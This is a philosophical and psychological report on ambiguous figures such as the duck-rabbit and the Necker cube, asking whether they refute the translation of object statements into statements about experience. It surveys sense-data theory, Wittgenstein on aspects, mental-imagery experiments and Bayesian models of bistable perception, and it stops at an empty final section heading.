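# Perceptual ambiguity and the duck-rabbit: does experience have determinate content about objects?

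## The question and the terms it needs

The duck-rabbit is a line drawing of an animal's head. Viewers see a duck facing left if they take the two long shapes on the left for a bill, or a rabbit facing right if they take them for ears. Most people can switch between the two, though the drawing doesn't change. Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion made it a standard example in the philosophy of perception, which studies how the way things look, sound or feel relates to the things themselves.

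One bold view in that field is phenomenalism, which holds that physical objects are nothing over and above the experiences that people have or could have. Some phenomenalists went further. They held that every statement about a physical object, such as "there is a duck on the pond", means the same as some statement about experiences, though perhaps a very long one. Figures like the duck-rabbit seem to make trouble for that stronger claim, and the argument goes like this:

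1. One stimulus (one pattern of light reaching the eyes) allows several percepts (several ways for things to look).
2. So appearance alone does not settle which object is present.
3. A translation of claims about objects into claims about appearances needs appearances that do settle it.
4. So the translation fails.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "appearance", which can mean the light reaching the eye, how things look, or what an experience presents as being the case. The argument means something different in each sense.

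### From the light to the object

Suppose Anna comes home late and seems to see a man standing in the dark hall. A moment later she sees a coat on a hook. The stimulus is the dim light reaching her eyes, which stayed the same. Her percept is how things look to her at a given moment, and it changed from a man to a coat. A change of percept without a change of stimulus is a reversal, also called an aspect shift or a Gestalt switch. The phenomenal character of each experience is what it was like for Anna to have it.

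Content is how an experience presents the world as being, and it can be correct or incorrect. Anna's first experience presented a man in the hall, and its content was incorrect because there was no man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares perceptual content to the contents of a newspaper story, meaning the information it conveys, rather than the contents of a bucket, meaning the things inside it. The reference of an experience is the particular thing it is about. Anna's first experience was about the coat, even though she took it for a man.

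An experience might fail to settle something either by being ambiguous or by being unspecific. "Meet me at the bank" is ambiguous because it has two definite readings, one involving money and the other a river. "Meet me in the afternoon" is unspecific because it has a single reading that leaves the hour open.

With these words in hand, one can see three gaps between the light and the object, and the argument tends to run them together.

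There is a gap between stimulus and percept, partly because of geometry. A stimulus underdetermines the scene, which means that many different scenes could have produced it. An object of width *s* at distance *d*, seen face on by one motionless eye, fills a visual angle θ given by tan(θ/2) = *s*/2*d*, so only the ratio of width to distance matters. A coin two centimetres across at one metre and a plate twenty centimetres across at ten metres both fill a little over one degree, and they cast images of the same size and shape. Broad's *Phenomenalism* describes a moving version of this case, in which a penny shrinks while the observer walks towards it at the matching rate, so the shape that the observer is directly aware of stays the same.

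Underdetermination is far more common than reversal. Any single flat image fits endlessly many scenes, yet a coin on a table keeps looking like a coin on a table, and a second eye or a step to the side usually rules out most of the other scenes. The duck-rabbit is unusual because viewers get both percepts. Each percept is definite. McGinn, in *Understanding the Duck-Rabbit*, points out that an aspect, once seen, is clearly a duck or clearly a rabbit, and that viewers see the lines as unchanged while the animals alternate. So the percept at any given moment can be definite even though the drawing is ambiguous.

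Even if we hold the percept fixed, it may not settle the content of the experience. Anna's experience of the hall may have presented a man, or only a tall dark shape with roughly a man's outline, and the hall looked the same to her on either description. The experience was incorrect if it presented a man, but if it presented only a shape, it was correct and her mistake was in what she took the shape to be.

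Representationalism holds that phenomenal character is identical with content, or that content fixes it. If a lemon looks different by candlelight, the experience must present something as being different, perhaps the lemon's colour or the light falling on it. (Older books also use the word for the view that we infer external objects from our experiences, which this report calls representative realism.) Reversals are a challenge for representationalism. Fiona Macpherson, in *Ambiguous Figures and the Content of Experience* (2006), argues that a Gestalt switch changes the phenomenal character of the experience, not just the perceiver's judgement about the figure. Uggé, in *Representationalism and Ambiguous Figures*, likewise starts from one figure that produces two experiences with different characters. A representationalist who agrees must find a difference in content for each such difference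 in character. That difference might lie in nonconceptual content, which an experience can have even if the perceiver lacks the concepts needed to state it. For example, a toddler can see the shape of a twelve-sided coin without having the concept of a dodecagon or of twelve.

Finally, the content of an experience differs from its reference, which is the object the experience is of. Identical twins in identical coats can give a passer-by two experiences with the same describable content, a woman in a green coat some five metres off, even though each experience is of a different sister. The description fits both women, so it does not pick out either. Everyday talk of seeing obscures this difference, because "she sees a duck" may report how things look or which thing is in view. Grabarczyk's *How to talk (precisely) about visual perception* separates a subjective from an objective sense of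 "to see" to deal with the duck-rabbit. On a natural reading of that distinction, the viewer of the drawing sees a duck in the subjective sense and ink on paper in the objective sense.

Premise 1 concerns only the gap between stimulus and percept. Premise 2 concerns which object is there, which is separated from the stimulus by all three gaps. Anyone who infers the second from the first must explain why, if the stimulus leaves the percept open, it also remains open which object is there.

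### Phenomenalism and why anyone wanted the translation

A round coin, seen at an angle, looks elliptical. Many philosophers, especially in the first half of the twentieth century, concluded that the viewer must be directly aware of something other than the coin that really is elliptical, which they called a sense-datum. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data*, a sense-datum has the qualities it appears to have, and its advocates have often added that those qualities are determinate (a red one has some exact shade of red) and that each sense-datum is private to one perceiver. A sense-datum also really exists, whereas a belief can be about something that doesn't, such as an apple that someone wrongly believes is in the fridge. On this theory, someone who hallucinates a red apple is therefore aware of a red thing that exists.

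If people are only ever directly aware of sense-data, as the sense-datum theory holds, it is unclear how they know anything about objects such as coins. Representative realists, Locke among them, answered that coins cause our sense-data and that we can infer the causes from the effects. The phenomenalists thought this hopeless, for a reason they took from Hume, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* lays out. We learn that one thing causes another only through experience, and nobody ever experiences the supposed external cause apart from the sense-data, so nobody could have grounds for the inference. Yet it seems plain that we do know about trees, rocks and buildings. Phenomenalists explain this knowledge by reinterpreting a belief about a tree as a belief about the order of experience, which only more experience is needed to confirm. The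 view sounds odd at first, but its main attraction was that it promised to answer scepticism by allowing knowledge of objects without any inference to something beyond experience.

Reducing objects to sense-data was also attractive because, if it worked, the world would need only one basic kind of thing where most people suppose two. Broad was unimpressed by this appeal to economy, at least in Bertrand Russell's version, but he was still drawn to the project and listed what a successful definition of objects in terms of sense-data would have to deliver. The objects would have to be neutral between observers. They would have to be able to stay constant while the sense-data connected with them change, and to change while the sense-data stay constant. It would have to be possible to state causal laws in terms of them, and they would have to persist, in some sense, when nobody is looking.

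Persistence is hard to explain if a table is just the sense-data that people actually have, because the table would then go out of existence whenever everyone left the room. John Stuart Mill dealt with this in 1865, in a chapter called *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, by adding possible sensations to actual ones. In his example, he sees a piece of white paper on a table and goes into another room. He no longer has the sensations, but he believes that he would have them again if he went back, and that this was true at every moment in between. Likewise, to believe that Calcutta exists is to believe that anyone carried to the banks of the Hooghly would have the sensations that lead people to say that Calcutta is there. Mill therefore defines matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation."

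Mill's possibilities of sensation come in groups, so a single sensation indicates many others, from several senses, that one could have at the same time. Other people also share these possibilities. My neighbour does not have my sensations, but whatever indicates a possible sensation to me indicates a similar one to my neighbour, allowing for differences in our sense organs. Mill thought this was enough to make the possibilities an external world.

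The argument is against translational phenomenalism, the twentieth-century version of the view, which is a claim about language, whereas Mill's was a claim about what matter is. The encyclopedia article *Phenomenalism* gives an example in which "There is a book on the table in the next room" becomes "If you were in the next room, you would have sensa XYZ". "Sensa" is another word for sense-data, and XYZ might be a rectangular, red, solid-seeming shape on a flat brown expanse. A full translation would contain a vast number of such conditionals, one for each position, sense and kind of lighting.

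This version was most popular from about 1930 to 1950, partly because it suited logical positivism, which tied the meaning of a statement to how one would verify it. If I verify a claim about a book by having certain experiences, the positivist is tempted to say that the claim is about those experiences. A. J. Ayer, the leading English positivist, defended a strict form of the doctrine in his early work, with "sense-contents" in place of sense-data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he began to give up the demand for translation in 1947 but still held that sensory experience justifies what we say about objects. Marion's (2009) *Theory of Knowledge in Britain from 1860 to 1950* treats the dispute over phenomenalism as central to the British debate throughout that period.

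The American philosopher C. I. Lewis often appears on lists of phenomenalists, though the label fits badly. He held that a statement about a physical object has meaning only if it entails what he called terminating judgments, which are about appearances alone. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lewis, Clarence Irving (1883–1964)*, he refused to take what seems to be the next step, that such judgments exhaust the statement's meaning, and argued for realism. His proposal was nonetheless the starting point for Roderick Chisholm's well-known 1948 objection that no statement about appearances follows from a statement about an object taken by itself.

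The demand for sameness of meaning gives premise 3 its force. Two statements that mean the same cannot differ in truth. So if "there is a duck on the pond" translates into a set of statements about appearances, that set must be true whenever a duck is there and false whenever one is not, including when there is only a rabbit or a good decoy. The appearances include all actual and possible ones, as Mill's groups already suggest, and a single glance from one spot provides very few of them.

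Phenomenalism without translation has recently found defenders again. Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, identifies physical things with potentials for experience, much as some materialists identify pains with brain states. Pelczar grants that facts about experience do not logically entail facts about objects, and claims only that a possible world with exactly our world's mental features, including potentials for experience, would have all its physical features. Since this identity claim does not require that talk of ducks and talk of experiences mean the same, the failure of the translation would not by itself refute it. Jonathan Riley, reviewing Pelczar's later book in *Michael Pelczar, Phenomenalism* (2023), calls the book a rare defence of a theory that fell into disrepute around the mid-twentieth century. Fumerton (2025), in *Phenomenalism or the Causal Theory of Objects*,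 asks whether a causal account of objects might be more plausible.

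## The duck-rabbit: one drawing seen as two animals

According to MathWorld's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion*, the duck-rabbit began as a joke in the German humour magazine *Fliegende Blätter* on 23 October 1892, and *Harper's Weekly* in the United States printed a version on 19 November. The American psychologist Joseph Jastrow based his own drawing on the one in *Harper's*. He published it in 1899 in his article "The Mind's Eye", to help show that people see with the mind as well as the eye, and again in 1900 in his book *Fact and Fable in Psychology*.

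Psychologists have redrawn the head many times since then. Brugger (1999), in *One hundred years of an ambiguous figure*, collected eleven later versions and had 100 students rate them alongside Jastrow's. Experimenters who report results for "the duck-rabbit" have therefore not always used the same drawing, and more people will presumably see a duck in a version with a more convincing bill.

Wittgenstein reduced the head to an outline with a dot for an eye. His drawing appears in Part II, section xi, of *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death. Recent editions title Part II "Philosophy of Psychology – A Fragment". Kihlstrom (2018) credits Wittgenstein and the art historian Ernst Gombrich with making the figure popular.

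### Noticing an aspect

Before introducing the figure, Wittgenstein describes an ordinary experience in a passage quoted in Artefacts of Writing's *Wittgenstein’s duck-rabbit.2* (2021). Someone looks at a face and suddenly notices its likeness to another. "I see that it has not changed; and yet I ..." he writes. He calls this "noticing an aspect."

A person may see one aspect of the duck-rabbit for years without noticing that it has another. Suppose Ben has the figure on a mug and has always taken it for a rabbit. When a guest asks what is on the mug, he says "a rabbit", just as he would call a fork "a fork". Then one morning he sees the duck. Wittgenstein calls what Ben did until that morning the "continuous seeing" of an aspect, and what happens when the duck appears the aspect's "lighting up". Ben had no reason to say "I see it *as* a rabbit" until the duck appeared. Philosophy by the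 Way (2022), a philosophy blog, explains the difference between the two reports in similar terms, and adds that both ways of seeing the figure are correct, so it is ambiguous and not an illusion.

Ben can see that the ink did not change when the duck appeared. Wittgenstein tests the idea that a picture in Ben's mind changed instead by asking for a copy. If Ben makes an exact drawing of what he saw before the duck appeared, and another of what he saw afterwards, the two drawings will match line for line. So if his visual impression consisted only of shapes and colours, nothing in it changed. Wittgenstein also distrusts the suggestion that the impression has an "organisation" and that this is what changed, because it treats organisation as another visible quality, like shape and colour, even though no copy can show it.

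Wittgenstein also imagines two pictures, one with the duck-rabbit among ducks and the other with it among rabbits. A viewer may not notice that the figure is the same in both. He thinks this gives us some reason to say that the viewer sees something different in each, although a tracing of one figure would fit the other exactly.

Wittgenstein is inclined to say that Ben really does see something different each time, rather than seeing the same thing and merely interpreting it differently. He contrasts seeing, which is a state, with interpreting, which is thinking and so something we do. People who interpret form hypotheses, which may turn out to be false. A doctor who looks at a grey patch on an X-ray and concludes that it is a healed fracture is interpreting, and a second X-ray might prove her wrong. Ben has no hypothesis that a duck is sitting on his mug, and no further evidence could refute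 him.

Seeing an aspect isn't quite like seeing a colour. Someone can try to obey the order "now see it as a duck", but not "now see this green leaf as blue". Seeing the figure as a rabbit also requires some familiarity with rabbits, or at least with pictures of them. Wittgenstein therefore says that the lighting up of an aspect seems "half visual experience, half thought".

Wittgenstein's contrast counts against the idea that Ben reasons his way to the duck. But it is compatible with the view, held by Gombrich and many vision scientists, that Ben's visual system does something like reasoning before he sees anything. An unconscious process of that sort could end in the state Wittgenstein calls seeing.

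### Switching, and how far viewers control it

During a switch, no line seems to move, bend or thicken, but the part each line plays changes. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) describe the change in detail in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*. The two long shapes are the duck's bill, which points the way it is facing, or the rabbit's ears, which point up and back from the top of its head. The back of the duck's head is the front of the rabbit's, so the viewer's sense of which end is the front changes along with the animal they see. Afterwards the viewer again sees one definite animal, as McGinn observed, not a creature halfway between the two.

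People can influence the switch between duck and rabbit, but they can't fully control it. The website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language describes the shift as a snap that may reverse itself even when the viewer doesn't want it to. Finke and colleagues note that it is difficult to reverse the classic ambiguous figures at will, though viewers can make a reversal more likely by shifting attention to a particular part. Tilting the page slightly can also change which animal they see. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, reproduce a map of people's eye movements by Hsu and Chen (2025), on which the area around the duck's beak favours the duck and the area around the rabbit's mouth favours the rabbit. People therefore follow the instruction "see it as a duck" much as they follow "go to sleep", by doing things that usually bring it about.

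Expectations also affect what people call the figure. Peter and Susanne Brugger (1993) showed it to people on Easter Sunday and on a Sunday in October. MathWorld reports that children were more likely to see a rabbit at Easter and a duck in October. The Psychonomic Society's *When too much inhibition freezes ducks and bunnies into their perceptual place* suggests that the autumn bird migration may have made people more likely to see a duck. The experiment relied on what people called the figure, so Easter may have changed how the drawing looked, or it may only have made "rabbit" the first word that came to mind.

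Looking at the duck-rabbit is often not enough to make someone see both animals. The psychologist Irvin Rock and his colleagues found that many adults who didn't know that a reversible figure had a second reading saw only one. Alison Gopnik and Alyssa Rosati (2001) found that most children under about five fail to reverse the duck-rabbit even after an adult has told them about both animals. In *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding*, Brandimonte and Gerbino (1993) showed the figure for three seconds to 25 adults who were new to it, and six found the second animal. In a later experiment, 5 of 45 students reported both animals after two seconds and 17 of 57 did so after five, although all of them had just practised on two other reversible figures.

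A viewer sees the drawing as only one animal at a time, but Melinda Jensen and Kyle Mathewson's 2011 study suggests that the visual system doesn't have to pick a single reading for everything in view. Someone who looks at two copies of the drawing side by side tends to see two ducks or two rabbits, but people can see one copy as a duck and the other as a rabbit if they have the right description in mind. Beckman Institute (2011) reported the study as evidence that the visual system is more flexible than psychologists had thought. Mathewson's follow-up, *Duck eats rabbit* (2018), examined which kinds of phrase have this effect, including the one in its title.

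Two copies of the drawing support premise 1 better than one drawing that reverses. When a single drawing reverses, the viewer has the two percepts at different times, and she may have moved her eyes or grown tired of the first reading in between. With two copies, she has both percepts at once from identical patterns of ink.

### The remembered duck-rabbit

Suppose Carla looks at the drawing for a few seconds, sees a duck, then closes her eyes and pictures the drawing. If her mental image is like a photograph, she should be able to find the rabbit in it, because all the lines that make up the rabbit are there. If the image is more like a thought about a duck, there may be no rabbit in it to find. Asking people to find the second animal from memory is therefore a way to test whether a mental image is an uninterpreted pattern or has an interpretation from the start.

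Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg ran the experiment in 1985 and described it in *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions* (Reisberg and Chambers 1986). They first showed people several ambiguous figures, so everyone understood what a reversal was. Next, they showed them the duck-rabbit for five seconds and asked them to form a mental picture they could draw later. Pilot tests had suggested that five seconds was long enough to memorise the drawing but too short for newcomers to find both animals. After some practice with a drawing of a chef that is also a dog, people tried to find the other animal in their mental image of the duck-rabbit. The experimenters gave them hints, such as looking at the image's "east corner" and then its "west". Finally, people drew their image and looked for the other animal in the drawing.

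In the first experiment, none of the fifteen participants found the second animal in their mental image, but all fifteen found it moments later in their own drawing. Over three experiments with the duck-rabbit, the totals were 0 of 35 for the image and 35 of 35 for the drawing. Reisberg and Chambers then showed the drawings to people who had never seen the original, who also found both animals. So the failure wasn't due to poor memory, since participants had remembered enough of the original to draw a figure that could be seen as either animal.

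Reisberg and Chambers conclude that a mental image is a thought in visual form. If I am thinking about tigers, I can't discover that my thought was about something else, because my understanding of the thought makes it a thought about tigers. They argue that images work the same way. Someone who forms an image of a duck already understands it as a duck and has no uninterpreted drawing to go back to. If the drawing is on paper, she can go back to it, set aside her first understanding and start again.

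If Carla already knows about the rabbit, she can still picture a duck and then a rabbit by dropping the duck image and forming a new one. That is why Reisberg and Chambers insist that the test must be whether people can discover a shape they did not expect.

Reisberg and Chambers tested their account further with an outline of Texas. People memorised a series of abstract shapes, rotated each one in their minds and then drew it. The tenth shape was Texas on its side, which the rotation should have turned upright. The researchers then told them that the shape resembled a familiar geographic form. None of the fifteen people recognised Texas in the image, though eight recognised it once they had drawn it. In another version, people thought of the image's left side as its top instead of rotating it, and seven of fifteen recognised Texas. Reisberg and Chambers explain that a person's understanding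 of a shape includes which side is the top, and that rotating the image does not change this, just as a square that someone tilts looks like a tilted square and not like a diamond.

The result fits their account, but it also shows that an image holds more than a label, because those seven people understood the shape as an abstract form and still found a map in it. Finke and colleagues set out to show that such discoveries are common. In one experiment they asked twelve students to imagine simple shapes together, such as a capital H with a capital X on top of it, and to report anything new. Possible discoveries included a butterfly and a letter M. Over six pairs of shapes the students reported 120 new geometric forms, such as triangles, and 39 new letters, numbers or familiar objects.

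To check whether the students were guessing, a further experiment gave the instructions in three steps and asked them to guess the result after each one. For example, they imagined a capital D, turned it ninety degrees to the left and put a capital J underneath, which makes an umbrella. Nobody guessed any of the final objects after the first step, and students did so in only 3 of 72 trials after the second. When they had carried out all the steps correctly, they identified the object 48% of the time. For the umbrella, 10 of 11 did.

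Finke and colleagues also argue that interpreting an image need not prevent someone from reinterpreting it. They imagine two machines that point cameras at a checkerboard and record whether the pieces form an X. One machine then erases its picture of the board and the other keeps it. Both have interpreted the board, but only the machine that kept its picture can later work out whether the pieces also form a tilted plus sign. A mental image might likewise be a picture with a caption that a person can change. Whether human images are like that is an empirical question.

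Finke and colleagues offer an explanation for why nobody found the rabbit in a mental image of the duck-rabbit. To reverse the figure, someone imagining the drawing would have to make several coordinated changes at once, to which end of the head is the front, which way is up and which part each line belongs to. The umbrella doesn't require this, because the instructions already specify where everything goes. Finke and colleagues suggest that the coordinated change either takes place at an early stage of vision that mental images don't reach, or needs the whole pattern to be active at once, whereas the parts of an image fade and have to be regenerated one by one. Under either explanation, the image would keep the geometry of the drawing, even though people find it hard to reverse.

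In later studies, some participants did reverse the duck-rabbit in imagination. Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992), in *Mental images can be ambiguous*, distinguish two kinds of reversal. In a reconstrual, the parts of the image get a new meaning, but its top and front stay where they are. In a reference-frame realignment, the top or front changes too, as when the duck-rabbit reverses. They found that reconstruals were common under all conditions and that realignments could also occur, especially after a suggestion. The suggestion could be explicit, such as a hint to change the figure's front, or implicit, such as a practice figure that reverses in the same way. According to Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues (2017), in *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues*, 40% of the participants in one of these experiments found the other animal in their image of the duck-rabbit.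 On this view, the chef and the dog did not help Chambers and Reisberg's participants much because reversing those practice figures does not require the same change of front and back.

Ira Hyman and Ulric Neisser (1991) explicitly told people to treat the back of the head they had seen as the front of a different animal's head, and 11 of 20 then reversed the image. Brandimonte and Gerbino suspected that silently naming the drawing also made reversal harder, because someone who silently says "duck" may store the word at the expense of the lines. They therefore asked half of the participants to repeat "la-la" while looking at the drawing, which makes silent naming difficult. The numbers below are for groups of twenty adults. The last row comes from a separate experiment.

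| Time with the drawing | Hint given afterwards | Reversed the image after saying "la-la" | Reversed the image after silent viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | None | 8 | 1 |
| 2 seconds | Which way to look | 7 | 1 |
| 2 seconds | That it is another animal | 13 | 4 |
| 2 seconds | Both hints | 10 | 3 |
| 5 seconds | Both hints | 13 | 12 |

Saying "la-la" helped people reverse the image much more often when they had seen the drawing for two seconds, but made almost no difference when they had seen it for five, perhaps because people who had longer to look stored more of the drawing anyway. In another experiment, 21 of 40 people reversed the image if they said "la-la" while looking at the drawing, but only 5 of 40 did so if they said it only while inspecting the image. Six-year-olds did about equally well whether or not they said "la-la", which fits evidence that younger children rely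 less on words to remember pictures.

In all these experiments, people practised on other ambiguous figures before they saw the duck-rabbit, so they may have looked for a second animal and glimpsed it while the drawing was still in view. Mast and Kosslyn (2002), in *Visual mental images can be ambiguous*, avoided this problem by not telling participants the study's purpose or showing them ambiguous figures beforehand. They used a picture of a woman who looks young one way up and old the other, so people were unlikely to notice the second face while they memorised the first. Participants then turned the image upside down in their minds. Of 44 people, 8 found the second face while memorising the picture, 16 found it in the rotated image, and 20 never found it. People who did well on a separate test of mental rotation were much more likely to succeed, whereas other imagery skills made little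 difference.

As Kamermans and colleagues point out, these participants also had fragments of the picture in front of them while they rotated their mental image. A control group who saw only the fragments did no better than chance at naming the second face, so the fragments weren't enough on their own, but they may have been necessary. Kamermans and colleagues therefore ran a version without fragments, and explained what an ambiguous figure is only after people had memorised the test figures. Of the 36 people who had not noticed the second reading while memorising, 11 found it in their mental image.

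On this evidence, Chambers and Reisberg's strong claim that a mental image can't be ambiguous is wrong. Some people do find a second reading in an image, which they couldn't do if the image kept only the drawing's meaning and none of its geometry. But the evidence also counts against the idea that an image is an uninterpreted picture, because people who could find the rabbit at once in their own drawing usually failed to find it in their image unless they had a hint, a longer look or something to stop them naming the duck. An image seems to keep much of the geometry together with a reading, which includes a front and a top that are hard to change.

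Reisberg and Chambers go further and apply this to percepts. They hold that the ambiguity of the duck-rabbit is in the stimulus, and that each percept is as unambiguous as an image. Part of their evidence comes from another well-known figure, which viewers see as a vase or as two faces. People who saw only the vase later deny that they have ever seen the faces. They remember a vase, although the faces had the same outline.

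Two studies from 2026 look for the point at which a vision-language model, a program that produces text about images, settles on one reading. In such a model, a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a language model uses them to write the text. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, examined LLaVA-1.6-7B. In the encoder's output, features for both readings were active together in 50 of 69 ambiguous images, including all 12 duck-rabbits, yet about 92% of the captions for the duck-rabbits mentioned only the duck. Artificially strengthening the rabbit features turned a third of the captions into rabbit captions. Agate concludes that the model settles on a reading after the encoder, in its language part. Takatsuki and colleagues studied five models from the same family. In the one they analysed most closely, the signals for "bird" and "rabbit" both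 rose in the later layers of the language model and competed until the final output. When they gave it newly generated ambiguous pictures, at most about 10% of the probability went to answers that named more than one animal, against at least 98% for pictures of two animals side by side. Both studies examine what the models write and how they produce it, and neither makes any claim about experience. The models share one type of vision encoder, so models with other encoders may work differently.

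### The drawing and the animal in it

Ben keeps looking at the same lines on the same mug while what he sees in them changes from a duck to a rabbit. With a real duck and a real rabbit, he would look from one animal to the other. So we need to distinguish the drawing, which he sees in the ordinary way, from the animal he sees in it. It is disputed whether he can see the drawing and the animal at the same time.

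Gombrich thought that a viewer can't see the duck and the rabbit at the same time. Briscoe (2018) sets out and defends his view in *Gombrich and the Duck-Rabbit*. Gombrich held that looking at a picture is much like looking at the world. The light reaching the eye is compatible with many scenes, so the visual system uses its expectations to project one, tests it against further input and revises it if necessary. On his view, we are never aware of the ambiguity itself, only of one reading and then perhaps another. He thought that we likewise can't see a painting's surface and its subject at the same time. To see a battle horse in a painting, a viewer must for a moment disregard the flat canvas.

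The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that seeing the duck and the rabbit is different from seeing a canvas and the horse painted on it. Nobody can see the figure as a duck and as a rabbit at the same time because the two readings are incompatible. A canvas and a horse are merely different, so someone can see the horse in the canvas while also seeing the canvas. Dominic Lopes similarly argued that although seeing the duck rules out seeing the rabbit, it doesn't follow that seeing either animal rules out seeing the design of the drawing.

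The experience of switching seems to favour Wollheim and Lopes. Viewers say that the lines stay the same while the animals alternate, and it is hard to see how they could tell unless they saw the lines throughout. Briscoe replies that surface and scene are incompatible, at least in part, because one region of the visual field can't look both like a flat opaque surface and like a space with solid things in it. But he allows that someone who sees depth in a picture can have an experience of a single consistent scene together with some features of the surface, a view he calls "weak onefoldness". On that view, Ben could see the position of every line while he sees the duck, and would lose sight only of the flatness of the mug's surface. A bare outline gives little impression of depth, so the duck-rabbit isn't much of a challenge to Briscoe's version.

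Gombrich's main target was an older idea, put forward by the critic John Ruskin, that we see only flat patches of colour and learn through experience to take them for solid things. Ruskin thought a painter has to recover this "innocence of the eye". Gombrich denied that there is any such layer of experience to recover. The older idea still has defenders, including the philosopher Alva Noë, who says that a silver dollar seen at an angle looks both elliptical and circular. The idea is also close to the sense-datum theorists' starting point.

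The duck-rabbit shows that premise 1 of the argument against translational phenomenalism is true, because the percept changes while the stimulus stays the same. But Ben is looking at the same ink on a mug under either percept, and neither percept leads him to believe that an animal is there. A phenomenalist can translate "there is a drawing on this mug" as "anyone who looked would have a duck-like or a rabbit-like experience, and anyone who touched the mug would feel a smooth surface." The reversal doesn't make this translation false.

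Someone who sees an actual animal in poor light might have the same two percepts, and a single look would then leave open which animal was there. But the translation covers more than single looks, and a duck and a rabbit look very different from closer up or once they move.

The duck-rabbit causes more trouble for describing the appearances themselves. A phenomenalist's translation describes experiences in terms such as "a rectangular, red shape". Described that way, Ben's experiences of the duck and the rabbit come out the same, as the two identical copies showed. To tell them apart, the phenomenalist could say one looks like a duck. But "duck" is a word for a physical object, and the translation was supposed to replace such words. If each attempt to describe the appearance brings the word back, the translation is circular.

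The phenomenalist might instead describe the difference in spatial terms. These could cover much of the switch, since Finke and colleagues describe it largely in terms of which end is the front and which way the long shapes point. But "front" here means the front of an animal, so it isn't clear that this vocabulary is any more neutral than "duck". A reversible figure with no animal in it, such as an outline of a cube, avoids this problem because its two percepts differ only in how the parts lie in space.

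## The Necker cube: one drawing seen in two depths

On 24 May 1832 Louis Albert Necker wrote from Geneva to the physicist Sir David Brewster, describing a "sudden and involuntary change in the apparent position" of a crystal when he looked at a drawing of it. The *Philosophical Magazine* printed the letter six months later. Mount (2014), in *Aspects and Abstracta*, identifies the letter as the earliest description of the effect.

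The Necker cube is a drawing of the twelve edges of a transparent cube, with no shading. Viewers see one face at the front and then, although the lines stay the same, the opposite face. Decades before he wrote about the duck-rabbit, Wittgenstein printed the figure in his *Tractatus*, labelling the corners of one face *a* and those of the other *b*. He concluded that we really see two different facts.

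### What the drawing leaves open

Some arithmetic is enough to show exactly what the lines of the Necker cube leave open, which is hard to say for the duck-rabbit. Let *x* and *y* be a point's position on the page and *z* its distance behind the page, so that a negative *z* means the point is in front. In a parallel projection, all the lines of sight run straight into the page, as they nearly do when a small object is far away. A corner at (*x*, *y*, *z*) then appears in the drawing at (*x*, *y*), whatever its depth.

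The table gives a cube with edges three units long and corners labelled A to H. The cube is turned at an angle because no true cube produces the textbooks' usual drawing of two overlapping squares under this rule. Lines join A to B, C and D; E to B, C and H; F to B, D and H; and G to C, D and H.

| Corner | Position in the drawing | Depth in the first cube | Depth in the second cube | Depth in a crooked shape |
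|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| C | (2, 1) | −2 | 2 | −5 |
| D | (2, −2) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| E | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | (3, 0) | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| G | (4, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| H | (5, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

All three shapes give the same drawing, because they differ only in depth. Changing every *z* in the first shape to −*z* gives the second, which is also a cube. The distance between two corners is the square root of (the difference in *x*)² + (the difference in *y*)² + (the difference in *z*)², and reversing the sign of every *z* leaves the last square unchanged. So every length in the second shape matches the first. In the first cube, C is the nearest corner and F the farthest, while in the second F is nearest and C farthest.

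The crooked shape is the first cube with corner C pulled three units towards the viewer. The three edges that meet at C grow from 3 units to about 5.5, 5.5 and 4.9, and the three faces around it are no longer flat. A wire model of this shape would look just like a cube from the front. Since each corner could be at any depth, infinitely many wire shapes fit the drawing.

Only two of them have right angles at every corner, apart from copies shifted nearer or farther as a whole. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the changes in depth from A to B, C and D. Two lines are at right angles when the products of their changes in *x*, *y* and *z* add up to zero. For AB and AC this gives 2 + 2 + *pq* = 0, so *pq* = −4. For AB and AD it gives *pr* = 2, and for AC and AD it gives *qr* = −2. Multiplying the first two results and dividing by the third gives *p*² = 4, so *p* is 2 or −2, and each value determines *q*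 and *r*. Each of the other corners shares an edge with a corner whose depths are already known, so its depths follow.

### Why people usually see two cubes

The geometry does not explain why people see cubes and not crooked wire. The usual explanation goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who suggested in the nineteenth century that perception involves unconscious inference. *Perceptual multistability* (2025), a review, traces today's Bayesian models to him. These models rest on a rule about probability:

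P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The probability of a scene given the image is proportional to the probability that the scene would produce that image, times the prior, which is the probability of the scene before the image arrives.

For the cube drawing, the middle term is the same for every shape in the table, since each would produce the drawing exactly. Only the prior can therefore make one shape more probable than another. If the visual system treats a cube as a thousand times more probable than the crooked shape before the drawing appears, the cube is still a thousand times more probable afterwards. But the two cubes are equally regular, so a preference for regular shapes doesn't favor either one. The probabilities have two equal peaks, one at each cube, with very little in between. Schrater and Sundareswara describe the same pattern in *Theory and Dynamics of Perceptual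 Bistability* (2006), where a strong assumption that angles are close to ninety degrees leaves two main peaks in the space of possible corner depths.

In practice the peaks are not quite equal. Schrater and Sundareswara note that people see the cube as if looking down on it in about 65 to 70% of their responses. This may be because people see most boxes from above.

People can also see more than two forms of the cube. Taylor and Aldridge (1974), in *Stochastic processes in reversing figure perception*, describe an earlier experiment by Taylor and G. B. Henning in which one person new to the cube saw 22 forms in ten minutes, and some others saw nearly as many. They suspect psychology students see only two because their teachers have told them there are two. On the Bayesian account, the extra forms would be lower peaks in the probability distribution, which people reach more often when nobody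 has suggested what to look for.

### How often the cube reverses

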